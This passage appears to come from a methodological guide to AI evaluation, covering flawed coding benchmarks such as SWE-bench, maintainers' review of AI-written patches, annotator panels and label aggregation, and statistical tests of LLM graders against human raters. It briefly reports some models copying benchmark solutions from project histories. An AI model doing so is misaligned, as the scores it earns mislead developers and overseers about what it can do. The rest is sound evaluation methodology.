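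OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the public set). Reviews by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%), and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the real share could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

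The engineers and the AI agents differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The best pass rate on the public set had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at most 70% are sound, so the model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the set. It may have guessed or memorized the missing requirements, or the tests may have accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories.

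One annotator can therefore confirm that a patch passed its tests, but not that passing them means the patch solves the problem. Having more annotators check the same test results would not settle this. It requires comparing the tests with the problem. Three developers did this for each SWE-bench Verified task in 2024 and still missed many of the flaws. The invented team avoids this difficulty by reporting the share of programs that run, which its labels support, rather than the share of tasks solved.

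### Asking the people who maintain the code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the pass marks with the judgement of project maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging accepts it into the project.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which had all been merged.

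The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human patches. METR used this rate to measure how strict and inconsistent the reviews were, and divided the AI models' merge rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were about 24 percentage points below their test scores, down from 35, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still have been rejected.

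Some of the rejected patches solved the problem in code that was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. The maintainers found that others hadn't fixed the problem or had broken other code, and those cases are direct evidence that the tests missed real faults. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, had similar results with larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

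In the 2026 study, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch in only one task. OpenAI's finding that tests often reject correct solutions could still hold. With only 27 tasks, the true share of tasks with a valid failing patch could be as high as 18%, and METR didn't choose the tasks at random. The maintainers also judged whether a particular patch was good, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests would reject good patches in general. Some of the bad patches METR had reviewed may therefore have failed tests that would also reject good ones.

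The 68% also shows that merging is a matter of judgement, since the same projects had previously accepted all 47 human patches. Part of the difference may be because standards have changed since then, or because the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The study cannot separate these causes from disagreement between reviewers, because no two maintainers reviewed the same patch. Only scikit-learn had two maintainers, and METR divided its patches between them at random.

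## Building a panel and combining its labels for a subjective outcome

No program can determine whether an agent's reply is harmful. In the hypothetical team's pilot, two careful annotators disagreed on a third of the replies that at least one of them considered harmful, even after they had corrected mistakes and clarified the rules. The team therefore needs a panel of several annotators who independently label the same outputs. Whom the team chooses, how many annotators it uses and how it combines their labels can each change the harm rate it reports.

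### Whose judgement the label represents

People with different knowledge notice different harms. A security specialist can tell whether a script would work on a real network. People likely to use the system can tell whether a reply would mislead them. People whom an output could hurt may recognise a danger that the others miss, as a stalking victim might with a phone-tracking program. A sample of the general public shows what most people would accept, but few of them could tell working malware from a broken imitation.

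Whom to recruit depends on what the team wants to claim. It needs specialists to claim that 2% of replies would help an attacker, and a sample of the public to claim that 2% of replies are unacceptable to the public. If it published either figure as the share of "harmful" replies, readers couldn't tell whose opinion it was. Dubois and colleagues suggest recruiting experts directly or through specialised platforms, such as Sermo for medicine and Respondent for law, and recruiting general annotators through crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific.

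Experts and the public can give very different results. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, whereas most such datasets have three to five raters per conversation. The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a "yes" to any question made that rater's overall rating "unsafe". For every conversation, one trust-and-safety expert also gave a label and a pool of five verified it.

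The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of the conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%, so the unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher by the expert labels. These experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have been applying a policy while the crowd gave its own impressions. Majority voting may also explain some of the gap, because it labels a conversation safe even if 45% of the raters found it unsafe.

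### What DICES found about annotators' backgrounds

Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104, of whom 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Overall, 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

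Groups of raters can differ widely in how they label the same conversation. In one example from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Only 36% of White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters. If those shares held in larger groups, a majority of five randomly chosen White raters would call the conversation unsafe about 25% of the time, and a majority of five Black raters about 84% of the time.

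Even with this many raters, the gap is uncertain, with a simple 95% interval of about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also picked this conversation because it illustrates disagreement. Across all 1,340 conversations in the dataset, which also had raters in India, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by race or ethnicity alone after controlling for the other characteristics. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to rate one "safe". Age also mattered, but the direction is unclear because the paper's text links greater age to fewer "safe" ratings, while a figure caption links it to fewer "unsafe" ones.

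A team cannot reproduce this with a small panel, because five people cannot represent 12 groups and one Black annotator cannot represent Black people in general. To compare groups, the team needs many annotators from each. To get one figure for the whole population, it also has to weight the groups by their size. For example, almost half of the 104 DICES raters belonged to Generation Z, so their unweighted average is not an estimate for the United States.

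Quality control is harder on a subjective criterion because an unusual answer may be sincere. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as suspicious, but they inspected each case by hand before removing anyone. Disagreement alone would be a poor reason to exclude someone, since it would remove the people whose views the panel was meant to include.

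Newer work suggests that raters apply their own standards from one item to the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used the DICES ratings to simulate a comparison between two models. One answered just as the human raters did, and the other gave the same kind of answers with 30% of them randomly changed. They then calculated a p-value, which is small when chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the models. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation picked new raters for every conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. Treating each label as if it came from a new person made the result look more certain than it was.

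### How panel size affects the majority

Suppose first that a question has a right answer and that each annotator finds it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the population is split 60 to 40, a randomly chosen panel can have a majority from the smaller side even when the annotators make no mistakes.

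| Annotators | Majority is right, if each is right 80% of the time | Majority is on the minority side, if the population is split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15.4% |

Extra annotators in the middle column remove noise, and five are enough for most purposes. In the right-hand column, a panel of five reports the minority's view almost a third of the time. A panel of 25 does so less often, but the split in its votes is more useful than the majority label, and recording only "harmful" would lose that split. The split estimates the 60% share with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 10 percentage points, compared with 22 for a panel of five.

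The middle column is also correct only if annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose one item in ten misleads every annotator, and each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of five is then right only 89% of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%.

The team cannot tell from the votes alone whether annotators sincerely disagree or some of them slipped. Suppose 80% of people sincerely say "yes" to one item, while everyone would intend to say "yes" to another but each person slips 20% of the time. On either item, a panel of five splits four to one in favour of "yes" 41% of the time. The team needs other evidence, such as the annotators' written reasons and their answers to items repeated later in the sequence. Someone who gives the same minority answer twice, with a reason that fits the transcript, probably means it.

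### More transcripts or more labels for each

If the team can afford 900 labels, it could get one label for each of 900 transcripts, three for each of 300 or five for each of 180. For estimating the average share of people who would call a reply harmful, a simple model gives the variance of the result, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = B/N + A/R + W/(NK)

N is the number of transcripts, K the number of labels per transcript, and R the number of annotators. B measures how much transcripts differ in the share of people who would flag them, A how much annotators differ in general strictness, and W the remaining variation between individual labels. With the total number of labels, NK, fixed at 900, the W term is constant. The B term shrinks as the team adds transcripts, so the average is most precise with one label per transcript. The A term shrinks only if the team recruits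 more annotators.

The table uses invented values of 0.09 for B, 0.0064 for A and 0.05 for W, and assumes that the team draws the transcripts at random and divides them evenly among the annotators.

| Use of 900 labels | Standard error with 5 annotators | Standard error with 30 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 900 transcripts, 1 label each | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 300 transcripts, 3 labels each | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
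| 180 transcripts, 5 labels each | 4.3 points | 2.8 points |

Here, going from five annotators to 30 helps much more than any change in how the team allocates the labels. Collecting one label per transcript is the best plan for estimating an average, but it is useless for studying disagreement because it can't show which transcripts people disagree about.

This helps explain why studies of the question have reached opposite conclusions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, tested how consistently repeated human evaluations rank the same systems. Rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The data contained only three ratings for each item, so the study could not test large panels.

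*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading a fixed labelling budget evenly worked better than concentrating it on fewer items. This held in all 15 budget settings, tested on collections of dialogue that people had labelled for emotion, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14. Further labels on the same item still helped, but by less each time. In one collection, the first extra label reduced a standard measure of prediction error by 0.583 and the next by 0.221. The paper presents these as findings about particular datasets, not as a general rule.

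*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied five datasets with categorical labels and found that adding labels per item improved reliability more than adding items did. Often 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough, with more than ten per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends calculating this trade-off when planning a benchmark.

Later simulations by Pandita, Welty and colleagues show how much the number of labels needed depends on the measure. The researchers looked for the smallest number that could distinguish their two simulated models. On DICES, with the same raters throughout, measuring accuracy against the most common answer required 5,000 labels, with 40 per conversation. Comparing the full spread of answers required only 1,000 labels in total, but with 100 per conversation. On a set of social media comments labelled for toxicity,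 one label per comment was best for measuring accuracy.

Both results have limitations. At 100 labels per conversation, a thousand labels cover only ten conversations. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but it would provide little information about the harm rate in 2,000 varied transcripts. Homan and colleagues describe the toxicity data as having five ratings per comment, so a simulated panel of 40 must reuse the same few people's ratings. The direction of the findings still makes sense, because studying how people disagree about each item requires many labels per item, while estimating an overall rate benefits more from additional items.

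The team in the invented example wants to estimate the harm rate and how divided people are. It could have two annotators label each of 270 transcripts and 12 label each of another 30, for a total of 900 labels. The pairs show how often people disagree across the whole sample, and the transcripts with 12 labels show whether a typical disagreement is one person against 11 or six against six. The team should choose the 30 at random, or with known weights, because transcripts chosen for being controversial would exaggerate the division.

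### Combining the labels on five replies

Five annotators, A to E, label five replies from the coding agent. D and E have worked with victims of domestic abuse. The replies and votes are invented.

| Reply | A | B | C | D | E | Share flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that steals saved passwords | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| Script that tries common passwords on a router | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 60% |
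| Hidden app that reports a phone's location | no | no | no | yes | yes | 40% |
| General explanation of phishing emails | yes | no | no | no | no | 20% |
| Program that removes duplicate customers | no | no | no | no | no | 0% |

A majority vote marks the password stealer and the router script as harmful, which gives a harm rate of 40%. The method is easy to explain, and a single careless annotator rarely changes the outcome, but the result doesn't reflect D and E's two votes on the phone app.

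If one flag is enough to label a reply harmful, four of the five replies count as harmful, or 80%. This rule suits a search for dangerous replies that someone will review afterwards. It is a risky way to measure how common harm is, because false alarms accumulate as the panel grows. If each annotator independently flags 5% of harmless replies by mistake, a panel of five flags 23% of them and a panel of ten flags 40%. Harm rates calculated this way are comparable only between panels of the same size.

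Requiring every annotator to flag a reply leaves only the password stealer, or 20%. This rule has the opposite weakness of missing harmful replies. If each annotator independently catches 80% of clearly harmful replies, all five will flag only 33% of them. In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to labels from two biologists who checked whether a system had removed deliberate errors from descriptions of biological processes. An error counted as still present only if both experts flagged it. They call this a conservative reference, and it is conservative about claiming that an error remains. Applied to harm, the same rule would be lenient, since one dissenting annotator could clear a dangerous reply.

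The rule for combining labels also affected the judge's measured agreement. The two experts labelled 20 cases with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, which at that sample size means they disagreed on one case. The language-model judge matched the second expert perfectly but had an alpha of 0.90 with the strict consensus, which flagged a case only if both experts did. The second expert and the judge must therefore have flagged the disputed case when the first expert did not. If one expert's flag had been enough, the judge's alpha would have been 1.0. A single case is weak evidence about the judge, but it shows that a grader's measured agreement depends partly on how researchers combine the human labels.

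The annotators could also discuss the replies until they agree. D and E might explain how abusers use hidden tracking apps and persuade the others, while A drops the objection to the phishing explanation. The panel would then mark three replies, or 60%, as harmful. Discussion helps when some annotators know something the others don't. But D and E could instead give in to a more senior colleague, so the team keeps everyone's original votes, as it did in the pilot.

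The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s for expert forecasts, tries to keep the exchange of reasons without the social pressure. It works in rounds:

1. Each annotator labels the replies alone and writes a reason for every label.
2. An organiser sends everyone the vote totals and the reasons, without names.
3. The annotators label the replies again, and may change their answers.
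4. The organiser repeats the exchange for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, then combines the last set of votes by a rule chosen in advance.

In the example, two of the other annotators might now flag the phone app, raising its total to four. One might withdraw their flag on the router script after reading that owners use such scripts to test their own equipment, leaving it with two votes. The harm rate by majority would still be 40%, but the second harmful reply would be the phone app instead of the router script. A scanner that flagged the router script would have matched the original majority but would now have a false positive. Anonymity protects D and E from pressure by a senior colleague, but they could still give way because they see they are outnumbered.

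### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same influence. Dawid and Skene's method from 1979 estimates how reliable each annotator is from the labels themselves, without any known answers. For yes/no labels, it goes as follows:

1. Take the share of annotators who flagged each reply as a first estimate of the probability that the reply is harmful.
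2. Use these probabilities to estimate the overall share of harmful replies and each annotator's recall and specificity.
3. Recalculate the probability for each reply, so that annotators with lower estimated error rates have more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

In the recalculation, the odds that a reply is harmful are

π/(1 − π) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ

Here π is the estimated share of harmful replies and m is the number of annotators. For an annotator *j* with recall αⱼ and specificity βⱼ, rⱼ is αⱼ/(1 − βⱼ) if they flagged the reply and (1 − αⱼ)/βⱼ if they did not. Multiplying these factors assumes that the annotators make mistakes independently.

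On the five replies, the first round raises the probability of harm for the router script from 60% to 89% and lowers it for the phone app from 40% to 18%. The probabilities then settle at one and zero, for a harm rate of 40%. By the final estimates, D and E each missed one of the two harmful replies and wrongly flagged one of the three harmless ones. (Five replies are far too few for real use, since the method needs enough labels from each person to estimate their error rates.)

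The result follows from the method's main assumption that every reply has one true label and any departure from it is an error. This assumption is right for a question such as whether a program runs, and there the method can identify a careless annotator whose labels would count equally in a majority vote. When the question was harm, however, the method rated the two people who knew most about stalking as less reliable judges of a stalking app, because they disagreed with three colleagues who agreed with each other. A more complicated version could let reliability vary by topic, but it would still assume that each reply has one true label.

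### Keeping the distribution

The team can also keep the share of annotators who flagged each reply instead of choosing a single label. The average of the five shares is 44%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would flag a randomly chosen reply, not the proportion of replies that are harmful. It could mean that everyone flags the same 44% of the replies or that 44% of the annotators flag every reply, so the team needs to report the spread of the shares with the average.

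| Method | Replies marked harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All must flag | password stealer | 20% |
| Majority vote | password stealer, router script | 40% |
| Dawid-Skene | password stealer, router script | 40% |
| Delphi, then majority (one possible outcome) | password stealer, phone app | 40% |
| Average share flagging | no single labels | 44% |
| Discussion (one possible outcome) | password stealer, router script, phone app | 60% |
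| Any may flag | all except the duplicate remover | 80% |

A filter that must allow or block each reply still needs a cutoff. Requiring any, most or all of the annotators to flag a reply sets a cutoff on the same shares. A cutoff of 40% would mark the phone app reply as harmful, along with the two replies above it. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff a policy decision. They give the example of Civil Comments, a set of online comments whose creators count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters do. The team should choose its cutoff before it sees the scanner's results, so that it can't pick the one that makes the scanner look best.

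### The dispute over a single label

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues that not every example has one correct label, and that disagreement carries information about the example as well as the annotators. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) applies a similar argument to building datasets and to training and evaluating models. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig et al., 2023) studies offensive text, where the people a text targets may be a minority of the annotators.

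The lynching conversation shows how that can happen. On a panel of 90 White and ten Black raters who answered at the rates Homan and colleagues report, about 32 of the White raters and seven of the Black raters would call the conversation unsafe. That makes 39 out of 100, so a majority vote would record it as safe even though most of the Black raters objected. Adding raters in the same proportions would make this outcome more certain.

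In response, those who combine labels can argue that a company must either release a reply or block it, and that precision and recall require a reference that is positive or negative. They can also point out that annotators in the minority are sometimes mistaken. The lone annotator who flagged the phishing explanation may have read it too quickly, and giving every dissent full weight would build such mistakes into the reference. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge in the DICES paper that researchers still need better ways to distinguish sincere differences from error and poor task design.

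A small panel also gives only a rough estimate of how people in general would label any one reply. If two of five annotators flag it, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of people who would do so runs from 12% to 77%. That is far too wide to support a claim that "40% of people find this harmful", although an average over hundreds of such replies can be fairly precise.

A team that wants a single label for each item can still protect an informed minority by choosing who is on the panel. If the question is whether an app would help a stalker, the team can ask people who know about stalking and take their majority label. A team that does this accepts the critics' main point, that a majority of whoever happens to be available has no special authority. The approach works well when the team knows in advance whose knowledge matters. It is less useful for a mixed set of 2,000 transcripts, where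 the relevant experience changes from one reply to the next and the team may not know that the panel lacks it.

The strongest objection to combining labels applies when a team discards the originals. A team that keeps them can compute a majority label whenever it needs one, but nobody can recover five separate votes from a single "safe" label. Pandita, Welty and colleagues note that many datasets lack persistent identifiers for their raters, so later researchers cannot tell whether ten dissenting labels came from ten people or from one. The invented team can keep this information by storing one row per label, with the transcript's identifier, a code for the annotator, the answer and the reason.

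## Testing a grader against a panel that disagrees

Suppose the team's harm scanner matches the majority label of a five-person panel on 80% of replies. On the criterion "the program runs", 80% would be poor, because a careful person would match the majority about 99% of the time. On harm, a person might do no better than the scanner. The team can't interpret the figure until it knows the human ceiling, which is how well one annotator agrees with the others. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about every score that compares a grader with the majority label, since individual annotators also depart from the majority.

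The ceiling on agreement differs greatly between tasks. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares six language models with human annotators on ten datasets. In one dataset, crowd workers chose among 16 ways in which two words, such as "shark" and "sharp", can be related. Two workers agreed 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the workers' majority label on 39% of items, which was enough to pass the paper's test for replacing a worker. In another dataset, crowd workers labelled what restaurant reviews said about the food, service, noise and ambiance, and two workers agreed 86% of the time. A small Mistral model matched the majority label on 78% of these items but failed the test.

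### Keeping the annotator out of the majority

If you measure the ceiling by how often annotator A matches the panel's majority, you will overstate A's agreement, because A's own vote helped decide that majority.

Suppose everyone agrees on 60% of the replies, and on the other 40% each person is equally likely to say yes or no. A newcomer would match the majority of five on all the clear replies and half of the disputed ones, or 80% in total. But A is on the panel, so A's own vote counts toward the majority. On a disputed reply, A is in the minority only if at most one of the other four votes the same way, which happens 5 times in 16. A therefore matches the majority on 69% of the disputed replies and 87.5% of all replies. If the scanner scores 80%, the team would conclude that it is 7.5 points worse than a person, although it does as well as a newcomer would. With a panel of three, A would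 score 90%.

The team can avoid this by comparing both A and the scanner with the other four people. Because four people can tie, it is simpler to score each label by the share of the four who chose it. A and the scanner then both average 80%.

A grader can exceed the human ceiling by agreeing with people more often than they agree with each other. If 70% of people would flag a certain kind of reply, two randomly chosen people agree about it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a grader that always flags it agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Calderon and colleagues prove that a grader which always gives the panel's majority label does at least as well as each left-out annotator on every item. Such a grader predicts the usual opinion better than one person does, but that opinion may still be wrong.

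### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Calderon and colleagues built this comparison into a procedure called the Alternative Annotator Test. They recommend at least three annotators, because leaving one out of two leaves no group to compare with. The procedure has six steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the grader, and the share who gave the same label as the annotator left out.
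2. Work out how often the grader's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the grader's. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the annotator's result, because human labels cost more. The suggested values are 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Test whether the grader's result is significantly higher than the annotator's reduced result. If it is, the grader wins against that annotator.
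5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
6. Pass the grader if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

For the test in step 4, each item gets a value *d* of 1 if the annotator's label fits the others better, −1 if the grader's does, and 0 for a tie. With *n* items, an average of d̄ and a standard deviation of *s*, the test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

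A strongly negative *t* gives a small p-value, which is evidence that the grader falls short of the annotator by less than the allowance.

The correction in step 5 is needed because each extra test is another chance to win by luck. It uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th one with

(i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

The grader wins on the largest p-value that is within its cutoff and on all the smaller ones.

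In an invented example, three trained annotators and the harm scanner label 100 replies from risky tasks, and the allowance is 0.15:

| Left out | Scanner fits the other two better | Annotator fits better | Tie | p-value | Cutoff | Scanner wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 81 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | yes |
| B | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.006 | 0.018 | yes |
| C | 1 | 10 | 89 | 0.032 | 0.027 | no |

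With three annotators and yes/no labels, an item is a tie if the scanner and the left-out annotator agree, or if the other two annotators disagree with each other. The annotators' count is 10 in every row because it always covers the same ten replies, those on which the scanner disagreed with all three annotators. The scanner's count is the number of replies on which the left-out annotator disagreed with both colleagues and the scanner. For A, d̄ is 0.01 and *s* is 0.44, so *t* is (0.01 − 0.15)/0.044, or −3.2.

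The scanner wins against two of the three annotators, so it passes. Without the correction it would also have won against C, since 0.032 is below the usual 0.05 threshold. To win, the scanner only had to be less than 15 points behind an annotator, and each annotator was a better fit to the other two more often than the scanner was.

The choice of allowance can decide the result. With the same labels, the scanner wins against none of the three annotators at an allowance of 0.1 and against all three at 0.2. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model failed at values below 0.05 and nearly every one passed above 0.3. The team therefore has to set the allowance before it sees the results. The paper's suggested values also let a grader fall further behind experts than behind crowd workers, on the grounds that experts are expensive and more reliable. This is questionable when missing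 a danger is worse than the expense of an expert's time, though the paper lets researchers choose a smaller value if mistakes would be serious.

Rare positives are a problem here too. If two replies in 100 are harmful, a scanner that never flags anything contradicts a unanimous panel at most twice, so it passes easily, even with an allowance of 0.1. In one real case, experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and the majority gave the top score 89% of the time. Only the small Mistral model had similarly lopsided scores, and it passed although its ratings of the summaries had barely correlated with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that the two harmful replies together count as much as the 98 harmless ones. Two replies are still very little evidence, so the team should also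 use a sample with more positives.

The test needs at least 30 items. In the experiments, 50 to 100 were usually enough, though an allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. A grader can pass on one criterion and fail on a closely related one. When the task was to describe photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The team should test its harm scanner separately from any scanner for something like rudeness.

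### When there is only one expert

A team may have one security specialist and no way to recruit a second. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for this case, in which the specialist and a few recruited non-experts label the same sample of items. The specialist's labels replace those of the remaining panel. The grader and each non-expert score one on an item if they match the specialist's label and zero if they don't. The other steps stay the same.

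Suppose the scanner matches the specialist on 84 of 100 replies and a non-expert matches on 80. Both match on 72, so the scanner alone matches on 12 and the non-expert alone on 8. With an allowance of 0.1, *t* is (−0.04 − 0.1)/0.045, or −3.1, and the scanner wins. If it also wins against at least half of the other non-experts, the team has a good reason to use it to label the remaining transcripts instead of hiring more non-experts.

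The result doesn't show that 84% is good enough, and careless recruits would make any scanner look good. It also can't show whether another specialist would agree with the first, which matters if the team publishes the harm rate.

### Replacing one label in each panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires each annotator to label a good number of the same items as the others. But crowd workers often label a few items and leave, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected don't meet the requirements of such tests. In one of them, a set of persuasiveness ratings for arguments, no annotator labelled more than two of the items used.

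Their alternative, AltRA-Test, leaves annotators' identities out of the calculation. (Calderon, Reichart and Dror are also co-authors of this work.) Every item needs at least three human labels and one from the grader. The test then repeats the following steps several hundred times:

1. Draw as many items as the sample contains, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
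2. For each one, draw three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of these panels in which the grader's label replaces one human label on each item.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If the human alpha is 0.40, the mixed alpha may be 0.06 lower. If it is 0.90, the mixed alpha may be only 0.01 lower. The grader passes if the result of step 5 is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats. Here are three repeats from an invented run:

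| Human alpha | Mixed alpha | Margin | Change plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.056 | −0.014 |
| 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.063 | 0.083 |

If 31 of 1,000 repeats end at or below zero, like the one in the middle row, the scanner passes.

The margin is easier to understand as a rate of disagreement. A mixed panel of three contains one pair of people and two pairs of a person and the grader. If two people disagree on a share *h* of the items, and the grader disagrees with a person on a share *g*, the average over the three pairs is (h + 2g)/3. As long as the grader gives each answer about as often as people do, the margin requires this average to stay below 1.1*h*, so *g* must be below 1.15*h*. A grader may therefore disagree with people up to 15% more often than they disagree with one another. If two annotators disagree on 20% of the replies, the limit for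 the grader is 23%. In practice the grader must disagree less often than that, because the test also allows for sampling error.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, where they knew whether the grader was more accurate than the people. The test passed 88% of the better graders with 100 items and 98% with 200, while passing fewer than 5% of the worse ones. It also made better decisions than the older test at the same rate of mistaken passes. One real dataset, a collection of small photographs, had reference labels that allowed a similar check. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

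They then applied it to 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can read every format, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. When the models were prompted to reason step by step, 71 pairs passed (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, 95 passed (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated because each pair had several chances to pass on the same items. A team that tries several prompts should pick one on its development set and run the test once on held-out labels.

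Passing depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one about the severity of hate speech and one about how lonely a writer sounds. Human annotators agreed very closely about loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with the most successful model lowered alpha to 0.61. In 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed, the panels that included the model agreed more than the all-human panels. Models that passed with 300 items would typically have passed with about 100.

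### What a pass can hide

The margin grows with human disagreement, so a useless grader can pass when annotators barely agree. Suppose the human alpha is 0.05 and the grader answers at random, with the same overall share of yes answers as the annotators. Two of the three pairs in each mixed panel then agree only by chance, so alpha falls by two thirds, or about 0.03. That is well within the margin of 0.095, so the grader would pass. If the human alpha were 0.40, random answers would lower alpha by 0.27, far more than the margin of 0.06, and the grader would fail. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random graders passed only when the human alpha was below 0.1, and they advise using the test only when it is at least 0.2. If the human alpha is lower than that, a team should first find out why its annotators disagree.

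As with a single annotator, neither test can detect a mistake that people and the grader share. A pass also supports replacing only one annotator. If mistakes are independent, the majority of a panel is right more often than any one member, so replacing the whole panel with a scanner as good as one annotator reduces accuracy. The scanner could take one of the five places, but if it labels all 2,000 transcripts alone, the team should also compare it with the panel's combined label.

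### Testing each group separately

A grader can also pass by agreeing with the largest group of annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel made up of a larger and a smaller group with different views. Graders that followed the larger group usually passed, while accurate graders that followed the smaller group rarely did unless the groups were nearly equal in size. For a team that wants to respect both views, Omar and colleagues suggest a group-wise version of the test, which draws each panel from a single group. Every item then needs at least three labels from each group.

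They tried this on the DICES safety ratings. Four models passed when the panels were drawn from all the raters: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and open-weight Gemma-3-12B, and the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They then divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latine raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

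This is weaker evidence of bias against one group than it may seem. All the failures were narrow, and requiring a grader to pass in 13 groups makes at least one failure likely. A good grader with a 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only 51% of the time, assuming the results were independent. Agreement among the human annotators was also low, with an alpha below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the groups.

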